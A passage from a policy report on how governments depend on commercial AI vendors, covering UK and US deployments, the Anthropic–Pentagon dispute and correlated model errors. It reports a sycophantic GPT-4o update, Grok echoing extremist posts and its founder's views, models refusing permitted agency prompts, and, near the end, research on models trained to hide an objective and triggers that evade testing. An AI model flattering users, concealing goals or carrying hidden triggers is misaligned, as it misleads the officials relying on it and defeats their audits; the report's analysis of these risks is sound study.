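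Human teams also misread responses, and they usually draw up their themes from a sample, while Consult uses every response. Departments often pay outside consultants up to £100,000 for the work. The benefits evaluation also found that Consult was about equally accurate for people with and without disabilities. But Consult could repeat one misreading across thousands of responses, and if the model is at fault, the same misreading could recur in other departments' consultations.

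Officials may also check less as they grow used to these tools. The Scottish reviewers wanted to stop checking every response, though they were not yet ready to trust the results unchecked. The Department for Transport already treats a formal check of the assigned themes as optional and asks staff to concentrate on the list of themes. That should help staff catch missing themes, but they could miss a lopsided error like the Scottish one.

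### The dispute over dependence

Newton-Rex told The Guardian that the government "can't effectively regulate these companies" while building their models into its own work. The government answered that the National Health Service both buys medicines and regulates them. The comparison is weak because a separate agency licenses medicines in Britain, and because AI models, unlike medicines, can help officials draft the rules that govern them.

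Shami Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, cited Horizon, the faulty accounting system that led to the wrongful conviction of Post Office branch managers. Newton-Rex wanted the government to keep a public record of Humphrey's mistakes. Officials pointed instead to their published evaluations, but each evaluation covers only one consultation. A public record would make it easier to spot the same mistake in several departments.

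The government's better argument is that it builds its own tools and can change the models inside them. Consult supports this, because its code is public and its engineers wrote instructions for a general-purpose model instead of fine-tuning one. This avoids one of the main obstacles that Garland describes for US agencies. The engineers would still have to test the instructions again on a new model, because the existing scores would not apply to it.

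Redbox is a less encouraging example. The government owned the tool, which offered models from three developers, but stopped developing it when Microsoft's product arrived. Changing models also does little about shared errors, because if the Incubator replaced GPT-4o, every department using Consult would then share the new model's errors.

Changing models would not necessarily reduce Britain's reliance on the United States either, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American companies. A department that replaced GPT-4o with Claude or Gemini would still have a vendor under US law. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America* and the UK government also includes promoting both countries' exports of "the full stack of chips, data centers, and models".

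## AI models on classified networks and in intelligence analysis

Anyone can read and dispute the British government's evaluations of Consult, but outsiders can't do the same for the models used in American defence and intelligence agencies, where the documents and the uses are often secret. These agencies advise the president on questions such as whether another country is preparing for war, and they have detailed rules meant to keep one agency's mistake from spreading to the others.

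### What a classified network changes

A classified network is cut off from the public internet, so a model on it has to run on computers inside the network. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had put OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies. The model could read their files but was not trained on them.

A vendor can replace the model behind its public app overnight. On an isolated network, someone has to bring the new version in and security officials have to approve it. Users may be left with an older model, and any faults in it can last until the next approved update.

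The Pentagon wants to make it easier to approve commercial AI for classified networks. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks* describes a study that Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, ordered in October 2026. The study will examine how vendors get authorisation and network access, and whether one approval could serve several military departments and defence intelligence organisations. A shared approval would avoid a lot of duplicated work, but it would also make it easier for all of them to end up with the same model.

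Isolation makes independent testing much harder too. A researcher can put thousands of questions to the public version of ChatGPT, but not to a version that has a different system prompt and reads secret reports. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that The Intercept had to sue for records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) also raises concerns about what Congress and the public learn about the use of these tools.

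### Which companies' models run where

In July 2025 the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI workflows for national security (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). But for classified work it depended mainly on Anthropic's Claude, which staff used largely through Maven, Palantir's military data platform. Michael says the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model" and calls this a mistake (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In at least part of the US military, then, many officials were using the same model, which is the first step toward losing independent advice.

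After a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use, the Pentagon turned to other suppliers. In May 2026, the War Department (the administration's new name for the Defense Department) published *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, which lists eight companies that will deploy their technology at Impact Levels 6 and 7. The Pentagon uses these levels to grade cloud systems by the sensitivity of their data. Level 6 covers information classified up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), and Level 7 covers more sensitive material.

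GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, is a separate system for unclassified work. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and versions of ChatGPT and Grok were added on 31 August 2026. All three are approved for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

| Company | What it supplies | On GenAI.mil by 31 August 2026 | Agreement for Levels 6 and 7 |
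|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | Yes | Yes |
| SpaceX, which now includes xAI | Grok | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | Nemotron open models, chips | No | Yes |
| Reflection | Open models, none released by May 2026 | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | Mainly cloud computing | No | Yes |
| Amazon Web Services | Mainly cloud computing | No | Yes |
| Oracle | Mainly cloud computing | No | Yes |
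| Anthropic | Claude | No | No |

The eight agreements are a poor guide to how many different models officials consult. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle matter mainly for the computers that models run on, and TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* noted that Reflection had not yet released a model. An agreement also does not prove that a company's model is already running. Michael named ChatGPT and Grok as models in use on Maven. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026), a July article about the Pentagon's chief AI officer, reported that GenAI.mil already hosted seven of the companies' products at Levels 6 and 7. This is hard to reconcile with the August announcements, which presented ChatGPT and Grok as new at Level 5. The July article may have confused the platform with the agreements.

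More than 1.7 million of the department's roughly 3 million personnel have used GenAI.mil, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*. Most of them probably use it lightly. In May the department counted 1.3 million users and "tens of millions of prompts" over five months. Even 90 million prompts would average about 70 per person, or roughly three a week. A small group could still be using the platform constantly, and some managers now require its use. One official told Vincent that staff must run each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. Pentagon officials have also boasted of using the platform to write reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*).

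The move away from Claude also shows that a determined buyer with a large budget can overcome lock-in, even when a model is deeply embedded in its systems. By September 2026 Michael estimated that 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, with the work on Maven finished months earlier. The department later told MeriTalk that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, eight months after declaring the company a supply chain risk. The change took most of a year under direct orders, and a civilian agency with less money and no such orders might never try.

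### From raw reports to a briefing

William Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence as policymakers delegating their "senses and sense-making" (Martin, in *AI and Expertise*). A president can't watch a foreign army assemble, so agencies watch it and explain what it probably means.

Suppose the question is whether a hostile state is about to invade its neighbour. The work goes roughly like this:

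1. Agencies collect raw material, such as satellite photographs, intercepted calls and an informant's account of a meeting.
2. Analysts sort through it and decide which few items out of thousands deserve attention.
3. They summarise those items and compare them with what they already know.
4. One analyst drafts a paper that opens with its key judgements, for example that an invasion is likely within a month.
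5. Colleagues and managers in the same agency review the draft.
6. Other agencies comment on it, and one that disagrees can record its dissent in the text or a footnote.
7. A briefer presents the result to the president or another senior official.

AI already helps with the early steps. The CIA ran about 300 AI projects in 2025, including some in data processing and translation (The Decoder, *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*). In an April 2026 speech, Michael Ellis, the agency's deputy director, said that AI "coworkers" would help sort material and flag trends (step 2), draft key judgements (step 4) and compare drafts with the agency's professional standards (step 5) (Defense One, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026). He added that the tools would not do analysts' thinking for them. His list did not include coordination between agencies or the final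 briefing. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, and the Defense Intelligence Agency are also reorganising to adopt AI quickly.

Ellis also disclosed that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) takes this to mean that no human was involved. Defense One's account is more cautious and doesn't identify the report's subject or the model that wrote it. A routine summary of foreign newspapers would be a much smaller step than a judgement about an invasion.

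A model's influence on the early steps of an analysis may matter more than its influence on the wording. If it ranks a report of fuel trucks near the border as unimportant, the analyst and the colleagues who review the draft may never read it. Pfaff (2026), who teaches at the National Intelligence University, makes a similar argument in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, published in the CIA's journal. Pfaff believes that AI already affects how analysts frame a problem before they reach any conclusion. The article is an opinion piece and includes no experiment.

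Some intelligence officers would change the order of work. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), an essay in the same journal, proposes that collection, analysis and dissemination happen at the same time and adjust to one another. The president might get a warning of the invasion hours earlier, but there would be fewer handoffs at which one person could question another's work.

### What the standards require

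The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, sets common rules for analysis in Intelligence Community Directive 203. According to *IC Analytic Standards*, ODNI first issued the rules in 2007, after Congress required someone to take responsibility for the quality of finished intelligence. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) lists five standards, one of which contains nine rules of "tradecraft", or working methods.

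Under those rules, analysts writing the paper on the invasion have to describe how good their sources are and separate what the sources reported from what the analysts assumed. Words for probability have fixed meanings, such as 55% to 80% for "likely" and 80% to 95% for "very likely". Analysts state their confidence in a separate sentence, because it concerns the strength of the evidence, not the chance of the event. They also have to assess plausible alternatives, such as a military exercise or a bluff, and name signs that would make each one more or less probable. If two agencies differ significantly, they should tell the reader.

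Each agency checks samples of its work against these standards, and an analyst who suspects bias can go to an ombudsman at ODNI. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, also took over the White House's AI portfolio in October 2026. He is now responsible for both the rules on analysis and much of the policy on AI.

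Human analysts do not always meet the standards. In February 2026 the CIA announced that its director had retracted or substantially revised 19 reports from the previous decade because they fell short of the standards and were not independent of politics (CIA, 2026). An advisory board to the president had selected the 19 from hundreds. Some former officials see political pressure coming from the other direction, and *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026) argues that analysts are learning to keep quiet because of firings and lost security clearances.

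### When the drafter and the reviewer share a model

If the CIA drafted the paper on the invasion with the help of a model, and the Defense Intelligence Agency used the same model to review it, each safeguard could still appear to work.

The draft would cite its sources, but if the model chose which reports the analyst read, a reader cannot tell from the citations what it left out. SC Media's *Finished intelligence without the tradecraft* describes a related problem. A reviewer can ask a human analyst which source supports a sentence and how the analyst graded it, but a generated paper can contain the right phrases about confidence and sources without any recoverable record of that reasoning.

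Alternative analysis depends on someone thinking of the right alternative. If the model's output omits the possibility that the troops are there to put down a mutiny, both agencies may miss it. Pfaff worries that AI will draw analysts towards the most common interpretation, and that it produces many convincing but wrong hypotheses. Both agencies could consider whether the troops' presence is an exercise or a bluff, and reject both explanations for the same bad reason.

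The dissenting footnote is the most vulnerable of these safeguards, because no rule can make an agency disagree. If 10 of every 100 drafts contained a serious mistake, a reviewing agency that works in its own way might catch seven of them and miss three. If it relied on the same model as the drafter, it might catch only two, and the other eight would go out with a second agency's approval. These numbers are invented, but review catches fewer mistakes whenever the reviewer tends to miss what the drafter missed.

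The damage may be smaller for several reasons. The two agencies have different informants and databases, so the same model would often work from different material at each. An experienced analyst who personally reads the intercepts can overrule the model. Reviewers could also tell the model to look for flaws in the draft rather than improve it, which would probably catch some mistakes. But AlgorithmWatch's test with the two politicians' emails is a reason for caution, because a model told to find objections may produce them whether or not the evidence supports them.

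It is also unclear whether the agencies share a model. Ellis said that the CIA wants several vendors so that the "whims of a single company" cannot constrain it. Ellis's concern is that a supplier might withdraw or restrict its model, and any second vendor would help with that. Pfaff recommends labelling the parts of a product that AI contributed, and using several models together with human judgement so that everyone doesn't reach the same conclusion. Using several models helps with this only if they make different mistakes.

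### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

American intelligence has already had a disastrous failure in which agreement between agencies was much weaker evidence than it seemed. In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate, which gives the agencies' joint judgement, stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Most of the agencies also believed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no active nuclear programme.

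In 2005, a presidential commission on the failure, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, found that virtually all the information about Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. German intelligence questioned him and passed his stories to the Defense Intelligence Agency, which sent roughly a hundred reports to the rest of the intelligence community. The estimate also cited other sources, including one the agency had already warned was a fabricator.

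An analyst could therefore read dozens of reports about mobile laboratories, learn that colleagues in other agencies had reached the same conclusion, and never come across a second reliable witness. The commission found a similar effect in the president's daily briefings, where repeated reports made the intelligence seem widely corroborated although it came from very few sources.

The estimate did contain dissents. Iraq had been trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which the CIA thought were for centrifuges that enrich uranium. Centrifuge specialists at the Energy Department thought the tubes were probably meant for something else. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed with them, and it also rejected the wider claim that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Post-war investigators concluded that the tubes were most likely for rockets.

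The comparison with a shared model is strongest on how much agreement between agencies is worth. In 2002 several agencies examined the evidence and agreed, but on the laboratories their agreement added almost nothing to one man's word. A model that sorts and summarises evidence for all of them could produce the same false reassurance. On the tubes, useful dissent came from people with their own technical knowledge. A reviewer without that knowledge who asked the CIA's model about the tubes might well have got the CIA's answer.

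The case doesn't show that AI would have made things worse. No model was involved, and the agencies also shared an ordinary human assumption that Iraq had hidden weapons before and was doing so again. Most agencies got the main conclusion wrong despite the dissents. Software that traced every report to its origin might even have revealed how much depended on Curveball. But once an agency knows that an informant lied, it can look up his reports and withdraw them. A model's tendency to dismiss a certain kind of evidence is harder to trace, because it isn't tied to a named source and may have affected thousands of small decisions about what to read.

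### The case for adoption

Agencies collect far more than their staff can read, so if a model doesn't summarize the material, often nobody will read it. Pfaff accepts that AI is well suited to filtering large collections and translating foreign-language reports. A model that reads every intercept could find the one about fuel trucks that an overworked analyst would not have reached until after the invasion.

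Speed matters as well. John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, said that the agency "simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach" (DiMolfetta 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). According to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, the head of the Pentagon's generative AI task force said that one agent had cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. Another reduced the time needed for an incident report at the football World Cup from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. These figures come from the developers and measure time, not accuracy. Writing an incident report is also very different from predicting a war, where analysts may not know the right answer for months.

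A more ambitious argument is that AI could make analysis easier to check. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* says that a finished report usually leaves out the hypotheses the analyst considered and the weight given to each source, because writing them down takes too long. With AI tools, analysts could keep a searchable record of every step, and reviewers could use it to check the reasoning behind the key judgements. Such a record would have been valuable in 2002. It would have to show which reports the model read and which it discarded, because an explanation the model writes afterwards may have little to do with how it reached its answer.

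## What a vendor can change from outside

Two officials who ask the same product the same question a week apart may get answers from different models. How easily a vendor can switch models depends mainly on where the model runs. A vendor can change almost everything about an app such as ChatGPT without asking the customer.

Some government versions are fixed copies instead. Anthropic's Claude Gov, a set of models for national security agencies, runs on systems that the government or its contractors control. The best public account comes from a lawsuit in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a copy the Pentagon has deployed, or see what staff ask it (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon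 and its cloud providers test before approving it.

Many agencies fall somewhere in between. They use a vendor-run model through an API and can often stay on a fixed version until the vendor retires it.

| What changes | Who can change it | How fast | Whom it reaches | Would the customer notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Vendor; for a fixed copy, the customer must also approve | A day or two in an app; after testing for a fixed copy | Everyone on that version | Often not, unless the customer keeps repeating the same tests |
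| System prompt | Vendor in its own app; usually the agency through an API | Minutes to hours | Everyone using that app | Rarely, unless the vendor publishes the prompt |
| Search and retrieval sources | Vendor for web search; agency for its own files | Hours | Anyone whose question triggers a search | Citations reveal what the model used, but not what it missed |
| Usage policy and refusals | Vendor, after negotiation with large customers | Policy usually at a new contract; refusals with a new model or filter | Every customer under that policy | Yes if the model refuses openly; less so if it gives a vaguer answer |
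| Price | Vendor, within the contract | Usually at renewal | Every agency under the deal | Yes |
| Access | Vendor or government | At once for an app; slowly for a fixed copy | Everyone on the product | Yes |

A vendor's change can affect a very large number of officials. GenAI.mil offered only Google's Gemini for its first eight months, and more than 1.7 million people had used the platform by the time ChatGPT and Grok arrived. If the Pentagon had approved a faulty new version of Gemini during those months, all of those users could have received it.

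### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began sending ChatGPT users a retrained version of GPT-4o, then the app's main model. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to the company's first notice about the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

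OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favor agreement. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the model. By Sunday 27 April the company could see the problem. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the old model, which took about 24 hours.

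OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so customers had no particular reason to test for a change. On the night of the import ban, an agriculture official who leaned towards a ban might have been told that a ban was an excellent idea, while a trade official who leaned against it was told that waiting was. Neither would have known that the model had become more agreeable that week.

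OpenAI's accounts of the update discuss ChatGPT and do not mention government versions. The $1 deal for federal agencies came more than three months after the update. Some officials probably got the flattering version, since many British civil servants reportedly use ChatGPT on their own phones. The British tools that used GPT-4o through Microsoft's cloud probably did not receive it, because the update was for ChatGPT.

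### Grok's instructions and searches

A vendor can change a model's answers even faster through the system prompt, because this requires no retraining. Two failures at xAI in 2025 show how much a few lines in the prompt can change those answers. Both affected the version of Grok that replies to posts on the social network X.

On 14 May somebody changed Grok's system prompt to make it give a particular response on a political topic. Grok then brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its review process. It promised round-the-clock monitoring and began publishing Grok's system prompts.

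The second failure began on 7 July, when a software update added old instructions to Grok, including one not to be afraid of offending "politically correct" people. The bot repeated extremist views from users' posts and praised Hitler. xAI apologised and said the instructions had been active for 16 hours. It also said the fault was independent of the underlying model, so a customer who had tested only the model would not have found it.

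Later that month xAI said that when users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, the model sometimes looked up what the company or its founder, Elon Musk, had said on the subject and aligned its answer with that. xAI changed the prompt to stop this. An official could have noticed the problem by reading the list of searches, but it would be much harder to notice a model ranking a meat exporters' website above a veterinary laboratory's. Agencies can reduce this risk by limiting a tool to documents they have chosen, but this lets their own staff leave things out.

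There is no public evidence that any of these faults reached a government version of Grok. The Pentagon chose xAI as a supplier within days of the July failure and added Grok to GenAI.mil more than a year later. People noticed the faults quickly because the public version posts its answers where anyone can read them. In a private government tool, each official sees only their own conversations, so a subtler instruction could go unnoticed for much longer. Notice periods in contracts and the federal "unbiased AI" rules are meant to address some of these problems.

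### Refusals, prices and withdrawal

A vendor can limit what customers do with a model by training it to refuse, by adding a filter that blocks some requests, or by writing a usage policy. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but the monitor cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Claude Gov's usage policy is only a contractual promise, which Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing.

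An ordinary commercial version is more restrictive. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used one and found that it refused some prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, according to the California district court. An agency can see a refusal and complain about it, but it is less likely to complain about an answer that leaves out a sensitive option.

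A price rise can affect advice even though it is easy to see and does not alter any particular answer. An agency that has to ration its use may drop the second model that its staff used for checking. Under a government-wide deal, many agencies would face that choice at the same time.

Vendors can also stop serving a customer. In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive said that the company gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. It could not immediately cut off a fixed copy of a model on a classified network, but it could decline to supply the next model, leaving officials with one that grew more out of date.

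### The demand for "all lawful uses"

The Pentagon began using Claude Gov in March 2025 under a special usage policy. The policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two prohibitions. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put similar wording into every AI contract.

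Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

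Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced that military contractors could do no business with the company, and in early March he formally designated it under two procurement laws. The two sides were still negotiating. On 4 March Emil Michael, who had led the talks for the Pentagon, told Amodei in an email about the latest contract wording, "I think we are very close here," but they never reached an agreement.

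Hegseth's main argument was that the president and the American people should determine what the armed forces do, rather than "unelected tech executives". On this view, Congress and the courts already limit surveillance and the use of force, and a company's terms of service would add limits that nobody voted for.

Michael also doubted that the military could rely on Claude in a crisis. He told the court that Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the department call them in real time to request an exception to one of the restrictions. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that media reports identify the operation as the January capture of Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's leader. Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection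 to that use. But the military relied mainly on one model for classified work, so any doubt about whether the supplier would agree to a use was a serious problem.

Amodei defended the restriction on autonomous weapons by arguing that current models are not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a human, and that supplying Claude for this use would endanger troops and civilians. On surveillance, he argued that the law does not yet account for what AI can do. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. He accepted that the department could choose another supplier and offered to help it switch. He also pointed out that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential.

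Anthropic's argument about reliability is strong, because a developer usually knows its model's weaknesses better than a customer does. Its argument about surveillance is more political. Many people would share the worry, but the argument would have a private company enforce a limit that legislators have not set. The Pentagon could respond to both arguments by buying from another vendor, and nobody disputed its right to do so. The lawsuits were about whether it could also punish or exclude Anthropic.

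### Two courts and two laws

Michael warned in a memo of 2 March that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations. The government largely abandoned this claim in the California case and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic, and that the company might secretly change a model before delivering it.

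On 27 August Judge Lin rejected that argument. She ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had penalised the company without first giving it a chance to respond. She found that the designation also failed under the procurement law in her case, which covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system. The ongoing negotiations counted against the government, because it is odd to seek a contract with a suspected saboteur.

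The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the second designation by two votes to one on 25 September, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. The law behind the designation covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. Katsas accepted that the company acted with "noble intentions", but its motives did not matter under this law.

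Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the two rulings are compatible because the laws define the risk differently. But the courts also interpreted the same events differently. Lin thought the government had punished Anthropic for speaking out, while the D.C. Circuit majority attributed the designation to the failed contract talks.

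The majority's view of training could affect every vendor, since all the large developers train their models to refuse some requests. In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer shares this concern in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), where it asks whether a logistics company would be a supply chain risk if it refused to send staff into a war zone without enough protection. The Pentagon's defenders could reply that the law still requires a finding that exclusion is necessary for national security.

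Anthropic filed its petition on 13 October, asking all the D.C. Circuit's judges to reconsider the case if the original panel would not. The administration opposed the petition on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because, since 2018, it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases.

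The Pentagon told MeriTalk without qualification that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, but Michael was more careful on CNBC on 20 November. Asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he answered, "Not for sort of war activities", and also ruled out using it in the Pentagon's supply chain or for purposes that Anthropic refuses, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His answer leaves open the possibility of other uses. In May he had described Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding software vulnerabilities, as a separate national security matter.

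### Cut-offs ordered by the government

The dispute was about weapons and surveillance, but it soon affected officials who worked on neither. After Trump's post on 27 February, GSA told agencies that it was immediately suspending all Anthropic models on USAi. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal employment policy, blocked Claude the same day. Within about a week, the Treasury removed Anthropic's models, the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, told staff to take Claude down.

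USAi makes it easier for an agency to change vendors, but it also let GSA remove Anthropic from every agency on the platform at once. Any official who used Claude to check ChatGPT's answers lost that second opinion. None of this followed from a finding that Claude had given those agencies bad advice. Judge Lin blocked the orders on 26 March but did not require any agency to use Claude again.

In summer 2026 the government restricted two of Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions* reported on 30 June that the restrictions had ended after a dispute of several weeks. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, wrote that Anthropic was expected to reactivate both models with the Commerce Department's permission, which implies that at least some users had lost access. Their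 outlet, Nextgov, also reported in June that parts of the National Security Agency had lost access to Mythos 5, but it linked this to the supply chain dispute.

Export controls are a particular concern for governments outside the United States. A British department could negotiate good terms with an American vendor and still lose access to a model because the US government restricted its export. Keeping a second American vendor would help if the restrictions applied to one company, as they did here, but not if they applied to all the most capable models.

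A government can also get what it wants from a vendor without cutting anyone off. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. A vendor facing losses on that scale might adjust its model to please the government, for example by making it less willing to criticise official policy. I know of no documented case, and Anthropic went to court instead. But ministers would find such a change hard to detect, because the advice would agree with them more often.

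### Behaviour hidden in training

Judge Lin found no basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. The government's remaining worry is that a vendor could alter a model before delivery, which is technically sound and applies to every vendor. Someone with access to the training process can teach a model to behave normally except when a certain topic, phrase or situation comes up. Tests that do not include that trigger will not reveal the behaviour, and nobody can yet find it reliably by inspecting the model's weights.

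In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues tried to measure how hard it is to find a hidden aim in a model. They trained a model to do whatever it believed the software scoring its answers would favour, even when users would not want it, such as adding chocolate to recipes where it did not belong. They also trained the model not to admit this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had its weights and training data all found the aim. The fourth team, which could only put questions to the model, did not find it.

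Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate, and all of them knew there might be something to find. But an agency that buys access to a model is usually in the fourth team's position, with less reason to be suspicious. Before the Pentagon approves a new version of Claude, its testers give the model realistic prompts and compare its answers with those from earlier models and from people. These tests should catch a model that has become generally worse, but they could easily miss one that gives poor advice only when asked whether to renew the vendor's contract.

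## How alike different models' errors are

An official who doubts a model's answer about the import ban can ask another vendor's model, but this is a useful check only if the second model tends to make different mistakes. Researchers have tested this in several ways, and the results depend a good deal on what they counted as a mistake.

### How much another adviser adds

Suppose 100 advisers each estimate how many days the foot-and-mouth virus survives in chilled meat, and the minister takes the average. Each adviser is typically off by 10 days, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. If their errors are unrelated, most of them cancel out, and the average is typically off by only one day.

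Correlated errors cancel less. The correlation *r* between two advisers' errors is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly. If all *n* advisers have errors with the same variance *σ*², and every pair has the same correlation, the variance of their average is

*σ*² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

The average of *m* independent advisers has a variance of *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent advisers who would do just as well:

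*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

| Advisers | Correlation of errors | Equivalent number of independent advisers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 0.77 | 1.3 |

The equivalent number never rises above 1/*r*, however many advisers the minister adds. That limit is 5 at a correlation of 0.2 and 1.3 at 0.77. At 0.77, the average of 100 estimates would still typically be off by almost nine days.

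The formula does not account for constant errors, because correlation ignores them. If every adviser overestimates by five days on every question, the average will be five days too high even if the correlation is zero. The formula also describes the precision of an average, so it does not give the chance that a majority vote will be right.

Correlated errors also greatly reduce how much independent advice a group of human advisers provides. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors. At 0.2, 100 people provide about as much independent advice as five people whose errors are uncorrelated. The 0.77 in the table is Spiro's figure for three frontier models, but it has a serious problem.

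### Wrong answers on multiple-choice tests

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues, has the largest set of tests. It uses published results from two leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on standard questions. The AI company Hugging Face's leaderboard covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford University's Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions.

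Two accurate models will agree most of the time because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models got wrong. On Helm, the two models gave the same wrong answer to an average of 60% of these questions, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

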